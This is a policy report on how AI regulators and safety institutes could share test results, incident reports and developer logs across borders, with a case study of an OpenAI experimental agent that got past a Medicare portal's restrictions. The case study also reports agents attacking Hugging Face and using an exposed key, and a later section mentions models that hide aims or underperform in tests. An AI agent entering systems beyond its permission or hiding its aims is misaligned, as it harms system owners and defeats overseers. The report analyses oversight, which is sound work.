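| "Gray area" | Early research, forecasts of capabilities, detailed test methods, test results shared after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Reports of cyber incidents at developers, test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets | Do not share with the network, but perhaps with close allies |

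Thurnherr's framework puts general testing standards in the first tier and detailed methods in the second, because some methods could be misused. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, testers have to try to elicit that help, and a detailed account of how they did so could be useful to someone who intends harm.

In the hospital case, the institute's test report on the released model would fall in the middle tier. The institute could send it to the hospital's regulator, perhaps after removing some details. The developer's internal logs would probably fall in the top tier because they contain proprietary information, so the framework would advise against sharing them with the whole network, even though they are what the regulator most needs.

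Thurnherr's claim about trust is a prediction based on the companies' incentives, not on their past behaviour. A developer that wanted to sell to the British government, or to get credit for having its model tested, might tolerate more sharing than she expects. She accepts that the argument would weaken if institutes gained the power to compel information. But that power would not reduce the danger of leaks, so it would justify wider sharing only with institutes that could keep the information secure.

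### What the institutes have agreed to share

The main multilateral group is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with nine countries and the European Union as members, and took its present name a year later. According to Thurnherr, participants at the first meeting committed to sharing, "as appropriate", research findings, domestic evaluation results, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools. This wording leaves each institute to decide what to hold back.

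The network's first joint test used Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had already published, so institutes in several countries could run the same tests and compare results without the developer's permission or exchanging secrets. Testing a public model together is a good way to improve methods, but members cannot learn much from it about an unreleased model that only one of them has seen.

Institutes and governments also made several bilateral agreements in 2026, all of which cover methods. Under the memorandum that Britain and Australia signed in Canberra on 25 May, their institutes will work together on best practice in testing, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Canadian and South Korean institutes agreed in July to exchange tools and methods, as well as guidelines for developing AI safely.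 They will also compare ways of dealing with AI-generated images and other synthetic content, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026).

The agreements are vaguer about sharing findings. Britain and Australia will share research findings and information about what frontier models can do, including how attackers and defenders could use them in cyberspace. Canada and South Korea will exchange information on "evaluations", which could mean test results or only testing methods. In a joint statement on 12 November, Britain and Norway committed to exploring an exchange of knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. An institute could satisfy any of these commitments with a general briefing that named no company.

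The announcements do not mention confidential company information such as developers' logs, security details or model weights. Britain and Canada came closest in October, when they renewed a partnership from 2024. According to their statement, reproduced by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they will improve how they share information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

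These channels already carry secret material, so they would suit information that could help an attacker. They also fit Thurnherr's suggestion that institutes might share the most sensitive information with close allies. But "sensitive reporting" could mean either intelligence about foreign hackers or a developer's account of an incident. Intelligence partners also normally need the sender's permission before they pass material on or use it in public. If the Canadian government learned through these channels that a developer had hidden a serious failure, a Canadian regulator might know about it but be unable to use the information in a case.

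South Korea, Japan and Norway are outside the Five Eyes. Britain and Norway plan to cooperate on cybersecurity partly through their national cybersecurity agencies, but their plan covers sharing best practice, which is much less sensitive.

The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* creates no rights or obligations, and cooperation also depends on each country's laws, policies and resources. A British official who had promised a developer confidentiality could not rely on the statement to break that promise. The securities regulators' MMoU is also non-binding, but its signatories have shown that their law lets them obtain and send particular records.

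Staff exchanges may be the most useful part of these agreements. Britain plans them with Australia and is exploring them with Canada. An official who has spent six months with British testers will understand their reports much better and will know whom to call when a model behaves strangely. But a visiting official who saw a developer's secrets would presumably be bound to keep them confidential, even from colleagues at home.

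### Incident alerts in the Paris Call

Governments have also begun to discuss warning one another about incidents. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders endorsed. They urged governments to set up systems to share reports of serious incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, mostly by video. Some of them signed a declaration known as the Paris Call.

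The declaration has three main commitments, and the third is on "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". It describes rapid alerts as essential. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, in which the more detailed wording is cautious. The signatories "recognize the value" of:

- strengthening existing reporting arrangements, so that they classify incidents in the same way
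- sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI, and other early signs of serious harm
- exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what it might cover.

The information could pass between companies, between governments, or from one to the other. This range is sensible because the first people to notice a problem may work for a rival developer. But the declaration sets no deadline for an alert and names no recipient, and the signatories have not yet decided whether they need a mechanism.

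They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which a regulator in a country without an institute could use to compare models. The developers promised to support independent evaluation where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing arrangements. A company that currently gives testers little access could therefore argue that it has promised no more. Governments promised to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers, who could use them to report incidents that a developer had chosen not to disclose.

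Critics have focused on enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks strong means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the declaration's contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

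The three may have signed late. The declaration was open to new endorsements, and the Dutch copy looks more recent than the Canadian one. The Dutch copy and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include the word "verification" in a passage where the Canadian copy lacks it. Global News also names Japan as an endorser.

But the Dutch list consists of France, the host, and the countries whose leaders took part according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Somebody may have copied the wrong list. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Burnham as joining a call, and Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening after the Dutch list appeared. Six is therefore the safe number, and Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone are unconfirmed.

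Nine companies appear on both official lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list adds Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to BetaKit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures are more useful than most of the governments' to a regulator that wants early warning of incidents at American developers, because those companies would be the first to know.

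### What ministries can require in South Korea and Japan

When the South Korean institute signed its agreement with Canada, its director, Myuhng-Joo Kim, said it saw itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa". The regulator is the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the AI Basic Act that took effect on 22 January 2026.

Under Article 32 of the Act, developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The threshold is 10^26 computing operations, as in California. Developers must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must send the ministry the results of all this work, so it receives some information without asking. Large foreign companies with no office in South Korea must appoint a representative there, who can submit the results on their behalf.

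If the ministry suspects a breach of certain duties or receives a complaint about one, Article 40 lets it demand further material from a company or send officials to inspect the company's premises and records. The ministry can then order the company to stop or correct the breach.

The maximum fine under the Act is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The fine applies to disobeying an order, failing to appoint a representative, or failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI. There is no separate fine for refusing to hand over documents. A company could therefore refuse the ministry's first request for logs with little financial risk, although an outright refusal would probably make the ministry more suspicious.

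Japan's ministries have even less power over AI developers as such. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage AI research and use. Under Article 16, the government can investigate cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing, so the government can ask them to cooperate but cannot compel them.

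Most large Japanese companies would probably answer anyway, because they value good relations with the government. A foreign developer with few customers in Japan might not. A foreign authority might get some help from other Japanese regulators that can compel records in their own fields, such as the privacy commission in cases involving personal data. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favours more exchange between countries on assessing risks but thinks they may supervise models differently, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*.

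Neither Act gives a ministry a clear power to compel records for a foreign authority. A foreign regulator could write to the South Korean ministry about a model that had also caused trouble in South Korea, and the ministry might treat the letter as a complaint and open its own inquiry. If the only victims were in a foreign hospital, the ministry would have to find a breach of the Korean Act, such as a failure to assess the risk, before it could demand the model's logs.

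## The Australian Medicare breach as a test case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out for almost three months. As in the hypothetical hospital case, the victim was in one country and the developer that held the logs was in another, so the breach gives some idea of how much an agreement like the securities regulators' MMoU would have helped.

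### From the breach to the hearing

OpenAI was running an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. Instead, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. It got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved internal files as well as aggregate statistics. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. Some accounts date the breach to 19 June because it was already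 early that day in Australia.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing older training and test runs, a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

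OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September.

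The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical staff instead of ministers. By the time of the hearing,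 OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### Which Australian bodies could demand answers

In September 2026, no Australian regulator had compulsory powers specifically over AI developers. Several bodies could demand information on narrower subjects, but none is known to have used those powers against OpenAI over the breach.

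An Australian parliamentary committee can summon witnesses and order them to produce documents, and parliament can punish a refusal with a fine or prison. These powers have little effect on somebody who stays abroad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear in Sydney and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026) reported that a Senate inquiry had also called Altman and Anthropic's chief executive. A hearing can produce useful admissions, but politicians cannot learn what is in an agent's logs by questioning an executive for a few hours.

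The police can obtain a search warrant if they suspect a crime. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which also says that the agent broke no current law. Albanese did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether this was why OpenAI had avoided charges. Australia's main unauthorised access offence depends on what a person knew and intended, so it is hard to apply to a company that gave its model a harmless research task.

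Since January 2024, an agreement with the United States has let Australian investigators order some records directly from American communications companies. But the agreement is limited to serious crimes and to data that a company handles for its users, so it probably does not cover a developer's internal training logs.

The Cyber Incident Review Board, which parliament created in 2024, looks more promising. It can review incidents involving novel technology, and can require a company involved to produce documents if the company has refused a voluntary request. The government instead announced a "rapid review" led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), with help from ASD, the AI Safety Institute and others. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* do not mention the board or any power to compel OpenAI. They cover, among other things, what duties AI companies should have to notify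 the government and share information during an incident.

Australia's privacy commissioner can demand documents from foreign companies that do business in the country, but only for matters involving personal information, and OpenAI said the agent had accessed none. The consumer regulator has a similar power if a company may have misled its customers. According to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*, other laws require operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents and provide information about their assets. Those duties fall on the organisation that runs the system, so an attack goes unreported if that organisation doesn't notice it. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

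An agency also has to address its demand to the right company. ASD first contacted OpenAI's team in Australia, but then arranged a call with the security team in San Francisco. If the Australian staff work for a local subsidiary, that subsidiary could say the logs belong to the American parent, as KBR's British subsidiary did. The privacy and consumer statutes expressly cover foreign companies that do business in Australia, so an agency could use them to send its demand directly to the parent, and OpenAI would have commercial reasons to reply.

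On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then its commitment on reporting is loose, because the recommendation only asks it to "consider" a mandatory system. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

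### What other governments knew

Nothing published so far shows that another government knew of the Medicare breach before Australia did. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face made headlines, and OpenAI told the European Commission about it before announcing it publicly.

Sharing reports about Hugging Face could not have warned Australia about the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not yet found it. But by August the Australian government could have known from the news alone that OpenAI's agents could leave a test and break into somebody else's computers. It could have asked OpenAI whether the agents had accessed any Australian systems. Without the power to compel a response, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's willingness to check and answer.

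The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also had a chance to ask Altman in person. According to Head Topics, they met in early September, about a week before OpenAI's email and three weeks after its security team had documented the breach. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

Another government could have warned Australia only between about 12 August, when OpenAI found the breach, and 10 September. OpenAI would have had to tell that government first. Even the Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

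### One request to six authorities

Suppose the planned Australian regulator already existed in December 2026 and asked six foreign authorities for the agent's logs and OpenAI's internal incident report. The table shows how much each could help.

| Authority | Holds the material? | Could compel it? | Could compel it for Australia? | Could hand it over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Uncertain; perhaps a report, probably not the logs | Uncertain, because OpenAI never released the model | Probably not | Yes, if a confidentiality arrangement covers Australia; uncertain whether one does |
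| CAISSI, formerly CAISI (United States) | Uncertain | No | No | Uncertain; probably only with OpenAI's consent |
| FTC (United States) | Uncertain; it has demanded documents on security incidents | Yes, in a consumer-protection investigation | Uncertain; depends on the Australian law involved | Yes, on conditions |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not | No | No | Probably not |
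| Britain's AI Security Institute | Probably not | No | No | Uncertain; probably only with OpenAI's consent |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | Probably not | Uncertain; needs a suspected breach of Korean law | Probably not | Uncertain |

The FTC is the most promising of the six. If the documents it demanded from OpenAI in October include the Medicare records, it could share them without another demand. But an agent's entry into a government portal may not be the kind of commercial practice for which the FTC can help foreign agencies. Australia might do better to have its consumer regulator make the request, if that regulator suspected OpenAI of exaggerating its safeguards to customers. The FTC could then use its assistance power to obtain any records it lacked, but the new AI regulator might not be allowed to use them for its own investigation.

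OpenAI could tell the European Commission that the AI Act does not cover a model the company never released, as some lawyers argue about the Hugging Face attack. The Commission also has less reason to pursue the Medicare breach because the victim was not European. But in November it asked OpenAI how many incidents there had been in total, so OpenAI's answer may mention Medicare. One line in a list of incidents would help Australia very little, since it already knows the breach happened.

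The breach probably falls outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the link to a catastrophic risk is weak. Even if OpenAI had reported it to the state, the report would not have included the logs. CAISSI could have received an incident report under its voluntary October practices, but would probably have needed OpenAI's consent to pass it on.

Under its May agreement with its Australian counterpart, Britain's institute could share any findings of its own about the model, perhaps after removing OpenAI's secrets, but it cannot demand the logs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory access to models and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's arrangements. The South Korean ministry would need to suspect a breach of its own Act, which is unlikely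 when the model was internal, the developer was American and the victim was Australian.

An agreement among the six that left their laws unchanged would hardly alter these answers. It could supply the confidentiality arrangement the Commission needs and reassure the FTC that Australia would help in return, but the other four would still have no power to compel disclosure of the logs for Australia.

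### What a sharing agreement would have changed

About 93 days passed between the breach and the day the prime minister's office heard of it. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach, and its security team then knew about it for at least 29 days before Australia did. The Australian government took another nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to ministers' offices. No Australian agency is known to have asked a foreign regulator for records during this time, so none of the 93 days was spent waiting for one.

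An MMoU-style agreement would not have made OpenAI find the breach earlier or report it sooner. It might have shortened the second period if OpenAI had promptly told another signatory, which could then have sent Australia an unsolicited warning, but OpenAI could more simply have told Australia directly.

Australia might not have qualified to join such an agreement. Under a screening process like IOSCO's, it would have been asked which of its regulators could compel a developer to hand over records, including on behalf of a foreign authority, and in September 2026 it had no good answer. Australia would also have had to name a law that OpenAI might have broken. Investigators could have cited the offence of unauthorised access, since the MMoU requires only a suspicion, but not a failure to report the incident, because Australia had no such duty.

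An agreement would have been more useful after 10 September, when Australia needed to check OpenAI's account. OpenAI had said in its email that its review found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to a system. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI contradicted that assurance in a public statement, listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more by then, or it may have meant different kinds of credentials.

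Accounts of the other websites changed too. When the government announced the breach, Marles said the agents' contact with three other Australian sites appeared to be "entirely normal" and to involve only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's system, and said it was unclear whether the information they retrieved should have been accessible.

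Services Australia checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI had not mentioned. Those logs could show what happened on the portal, but not how the agent had decided to get around the restrictions, what it did with the files afterwards, or whether anyone at OpenAI received a warning in June. That information could only come from OpenAI's records, and an independent copy of them from another regulator would have let Australia check the company's answers.

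The benefit would have been modest in this case, since the Australian government considered the direct harm minor. If the agent had copied patients' records, investigators would have needed to know quickly where the copies had gone, and waiting for the company to correct its account could have been dangerous. An agreement with no deadline for replies, like the MMoU, might still have been too slow.

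### A duty to tell the affected government

Requiring developers to notify affected governments directly would have saved more time. If a 72-hour rule like New York's had required OpenAI to notify foreign governments, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day limit would have saved 14 days. The delay mattered because the portal stayed online until 15 September with the same flaw, which somebody else could have found.

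A deadline would also have discouraged OpenAI from waiting until it understood the facts. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned it was better to share partial information early. He said it now monitored models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. This suggests early notice is practical. But OpenAI gave that notice voluntarily, days before its executive appeared before an Australian committee, so it is weak evidence of how a developer would behave without such scrutiny.

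The main limitation is late detection. Even with a 72-hour rule, Australia would have learned of the breach 58 days after it happened. A duty that begins only when a developer discovers an incident may also discourage developers from looking for incidents. OpenAI's review of its old records was costing more than $500,000 a day by early October, and a company that never started such a review would have had nothing to report. A notification rule therefore needs an accompanying duty to monitor models. The Australian government is considering both, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which lists security controls throughout development and rapid notification among six possible obligations.

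Governments also need a place to receive the notices. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and Services Australia first rated the incident low-impact. It still had not told the AI Safety Institute when a minister's adviser asked about the incident on 19 September. Australia could probably have saved most of those nine days by giving developers one contact point, staffed around the clock, with instructions on whom to alert.

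Enforcing the duty abroad would be harder. OpenAI has staff and customers in Australia, so it could not dismiss an Australian fine as easily as 4chan dismissed Ofcom's. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted by Bot Mutiny, thinks even fines are inadequate because the companies are so rich, and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. A developer with no presence in Australia could ignore the duty altogether. The duty would be easier to enforce if the developer's home country required it to notify any foreign government whose systems its models had entered, but California's law does not require this.

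Australia's review also suggested protecting companies that report promptly. The protection would resemble the existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the government may use cyber incident information that a company gives the Australian Signals Directorate. This would encourage early reporting. But if Australia promised not to use a report against the developer, it might also have to withhold the report from any foreign regulator that would use it that way.

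All six obligations on the Australian government's list would fall on companies. If parliament enacted only those, the new regulator could learn of incidents faster and might be able to demand a developer's logs for its own cases, but it could not obtain an Australian company's records for a foreign regulator. The FTC must consider whether a requesting authority would help in return, so lacking that power could weaken Australia's own requests.

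## What an agreement between AI regulators would have to contain

IOSCO wrote the MMoU for regulators that already did much the same job. The jobs of AI authorities in 2026 vary more, so an agreement among them would need different clauses and would probably start with few members.

### What securities regulators had in common

By 2002 most securities regulators policed similar offences. Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found insider-dealing laws in 87 of the 103 countries that had stock markets in the late 1990s, although only 38 had prosecuted anyone under them. AI has no comparable offence, and after OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, it was unclear whether anyone had broken Australian law.

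Developers' duties are becoming more alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026, finds four measures that recur in US and foreign legislation on frontier models. It adds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did passed. A regulator could cite a breach of a common duty in a request for information, but companies will seldom breach duties they already meet.

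The bank and brokerage records that securities regulators exchange are similar across countries, but developers still largely decide what an AI agent's log contains. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025, but reports that follow it can still be based on very different logs.

AI authorities' mandates differ more than securities regulators' did. The bodies that might have helped Australia included a consumer agency, a testing centre and a state emergency office. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that even inside the European Union, where national authorities enforce the same Act, their structures and resources vary enough to risk inconsistent enforcement.

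Few countries have much practice in warning one another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for joining international bodies and sharing standards. Fewer than 30 per cent had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near-misses. The assessment counts notification, case sharing and joint exercises together, so it may understate how many countries do one of the three.

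### Proposals that come close

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that adapts the MMoU itself to AI regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) comes nearest, proposing an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies. The organisation would check whether each country had adopted agreed safety standards in law and could reliably enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified countries.

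Certification would resemble IOSCO's screening, in that outsiders examine a country's law before admitting it. It would show that the country regulates its developers well, but would not by itself give a foreign regulator a way to obtain a particular developer's logs.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that safety institutes alert one another when a model shows early signs of a dangerous capability. As evidence that this is feasible, it cites memoranda between financial regulators, including the SEC and its British counterpart, and others on nuclear safety and disease control. The financial memoranda are a weak precedent for institutes, because the regulators that signed them can compel companies to disclose information.

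*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) recommends a global database of AI incidents for financial regulators, drawing on reporting systems in healthcare and aviation. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* suggests a central repository for the transparency and audit reports that local laws require. In 2026, G7 leaders called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about frontier AI risks, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks*. A shared database can help regulators notice when the same fault occurs in several countries, but it can contain only information that someone already has and may lawfully disclose.

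### Who could join, and at which level

Signatories should be public authorities, as they are under the MMoU. This could matter in the United States. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokers, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic would prefer a federal agency that could block a model's release. The SEC, which oversees FINRA, signed the MMoU for American securities regulation. A private AI regulator would similarly need a public agency to oversee it and sign on its behalf.

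An agreement between AI regulators could have two tiers. Full signatories would have compulsory power, assistance power and an information gateway, and could ask one another to compel records. Associates would lack at least one of the three. They could exchange only information they already held and could lawfully send, but would take part in incident alerts.

A safety institute could therefore join as an associate. It could share its testing methods and findings and, with the developer's consent, a developer's confidential material. It could not ask a full signatory to compel a developer to hand over logs, because it could not do the same in return. IOSCO's EMMoU also has two tiers, but regulators in both have compulsory powers.

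Applicants for full status would answer eight questions about their legal powers. For each question, the right-hand column lists authorities that would have difficulty with it in December 2026.

| Question | Who would have difficulty |
|---|---|
| 1. Can you require developers, cloud companies and outside testers to produce records, and penalise a refusal? | The British institute and CAISSI, which rely on consent |
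| 2. Do your powers cover models that a developer is still training or uses only internally? | The European Commission, if the AI Act does not apply before release |
| 3. Can you use them for a foreign authority even if nobody may have broken your country's law? | The Commission and South Korea's ministry |
| 4. Can you do so for every danger the agreement covers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control? | The FTC, which can assist only on certain commercial practices |
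| 5. Can you send trade secrets abroad without the developer's consent, and let the recipient use them in legal proceedings? | California's emergency office; perhaps the Commission, if the proceedings are public |
| 6. Can another part of your government stop you, and on what grounds? | Any authority that needs a security ministry's approval |
| 7. Must developers record what their agents do, and keep the records for a fixed period? | Australia, at least until its planned law passes |
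| 8. Can you store foreign records securely, exempt them from public-records requests and punish leaks? | Any authority without a suitable exemption |

None of the six authorities that Australia might have asked about the Medicare breach would clearly pass all eight tests, so the agreement would have no full members at first. Even the Commission, which has the strongest powers over frontier developers, would join as an associate. Associates could start work at once, but the clauses on compelled records would not take effect until at least two authorities qualified as full members.

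Examiners should also test whether an authority can use its powers in practice. Trager and colleagues would borrow from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body on money laundering, which assesses 11 practical outcomes as well as countries' laws. An examiner could send each applicant a request about an invented incident and time the reply. The exercise might reveal that another ministry had to approve the reply, as Chinese departments did with the audit papers. However, a government could cooperate in an exercise and still refuse a real request.

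Associates might never advance to full status. Kenya, Malaysia and Spain brought the EMMoU to 30 signatories when they joined in 2025, according to Mondo Visione, while about 130 regulators could still use the MMoU. The agreement could therefore limit associate status to five years and let a government renew it only by publishing a timetable for legislation.

A country could qualify by turning its institute into a regulator, as the campaign group ControlAI recommends. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* instead recommends that the British institute focus on science at arm's length from government, and says the institute's cooperative approach has been effective so far. The MMoU already lets a signatory rely on another public body, so a separate regulator could sign and compel the records with the institute's technical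 help.

### The minimum records

The MMoU requires records detailed enough to reconstruct a trade. An AI agreement could require enough to reconstruct an incident:

- which version of the model was involved, and who was running it
- what instructions, tools and permissions it had
- what it did, and when
- what warnings the developer's monitoring produced, and when staff saw them
- whether earlier tests had shown the same behaviour, and what the developer did about it.

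In the hospital case, these records would show whether the model had ignored an instruction or the hospital had allowed it to delete appointments, and whether the developer had seen the problem before. The requesting authority could not get all of this information from the hospital alone.

The list leaves out model weights, source code and details of the developer's security. A regulator that needed them would have to explain why the incident records were not enough, and would normally inspect them on the developer's machines.

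Developers already share some information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that members of this industry body signed in March 2025. The agreement covers exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Regulators could use the same categories to warn one another, although these suit general warnings better than the facts of a single accident.

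An agent's logs may also contain patients' names or customers' conversations. AI regulators in Europe would probably need an additional privacy arrangement, as European securities regulators did.

### Permitted uses

An AI agreement could keep the MMoU's basic rule, which lets a requesting authority use records for the purpose stated in its request, including enforcement. It should also forbid governments from using the records to help their own developers or to build more capable models. Without that ban, a company could reasonably suspect that a foreign government was asking about safety to learn the company's methods.

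The Frontier Model Forum has a similar rule for its members, which compete with one another. They may use the information they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, such as designing tests, repairing flaws and preparing for incidents. These purposes do not include penalising the company that supplied the information. This restriction makes sense among competitors, but a regulator often wants records so that it can bring a case.

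The permitted uses could therefore depend on how an authority got the information. If a developer had volunteered it to an institute, no signatory could use it as evidence to penalise the developer. A regulator could still compel disclosure of the underlying records and use those in proceedings. If the records included instructions for a dangerous attack, the court would have to hear that part in private. A regulator whose country's courts could not do this would have to say so in its request.

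### Secure storage

The MMoU's confidentiality clauses govern who may see the records but don't set a technical standard for storing them, which an AI agreement would need. Pistillo and Stix suggest that institutes strengthen protection as a model approaches a dangerous capability, and classify the information if necessary. An AI agreement could follow the EU's agreement with Britain on classified information, which requires the recipient to give the information equivalent protection, limit access to staff with security clearance, and obtain written approval before disclosing it.

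They also suggest using "tearlines", a practice from intelligence work. A tearline is a section of a secret report that gives partners enough detail to act on without revealing sources or methods. A regulator could learn that a certain version of a model would delete hospital records when given a common instruction, without learning how testers had bypassed its safeguards.

Classifying everything would be a mistake because many officials at a small regulator would lack clearance, and the regulator might not be able to use the evidence in court. Incident logs could usually be shared as ordinary confidential information, with stricter limits on detailed test methods. Officials could view security details at the developer's premises without taking copies, much as American inspectors view sensitive items in Chinese audit papers.

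### Urgent alerts

Futures regulators agreed the Boca Declaration in 1996, after the collapse of Barings, a British bank. Unlike the MMoU, it specifies events that prompt regulators to share information, such as a sharp fall in an exchange member's financial resources. The CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, includes the declaration in its list, *Memoranda of Understanding*.

An AI agreement could set its own triggers for notification, including an agent's unauthorised entry into a system abroad, the theft of model weights, and a model's escape from its developer's control. An authority that learned of such an incident would have to tell the affected country within 24 hours. The notice would need to include only the time, the system involved, what to disconnect and whom to call.

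The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines are sometimes set as if a company had already found the cause of an incident, which leads to unreliable reports. Its members have an interest in longer deadlines, but the concern is reasonable. The agreement could provide for a short alert at once and an explanation later. Australia, for example, could have closed the Medicare portal without knowing why the agent had entered it.

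Alerts could also cover test results. Pistillo and Stix propose dividing the path towards a dangerous capability into zones and sending an alert when a model enters each one. One of their examples is scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developer. A model that understands that other people can affect it is at an early stage, while one that deliberately performs badly in tests is much closer to scheming. The institutes would first have to agree on the zones, and too many zones would produce so many alerts that officials would begin to ignore them.

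### Continuing supervision

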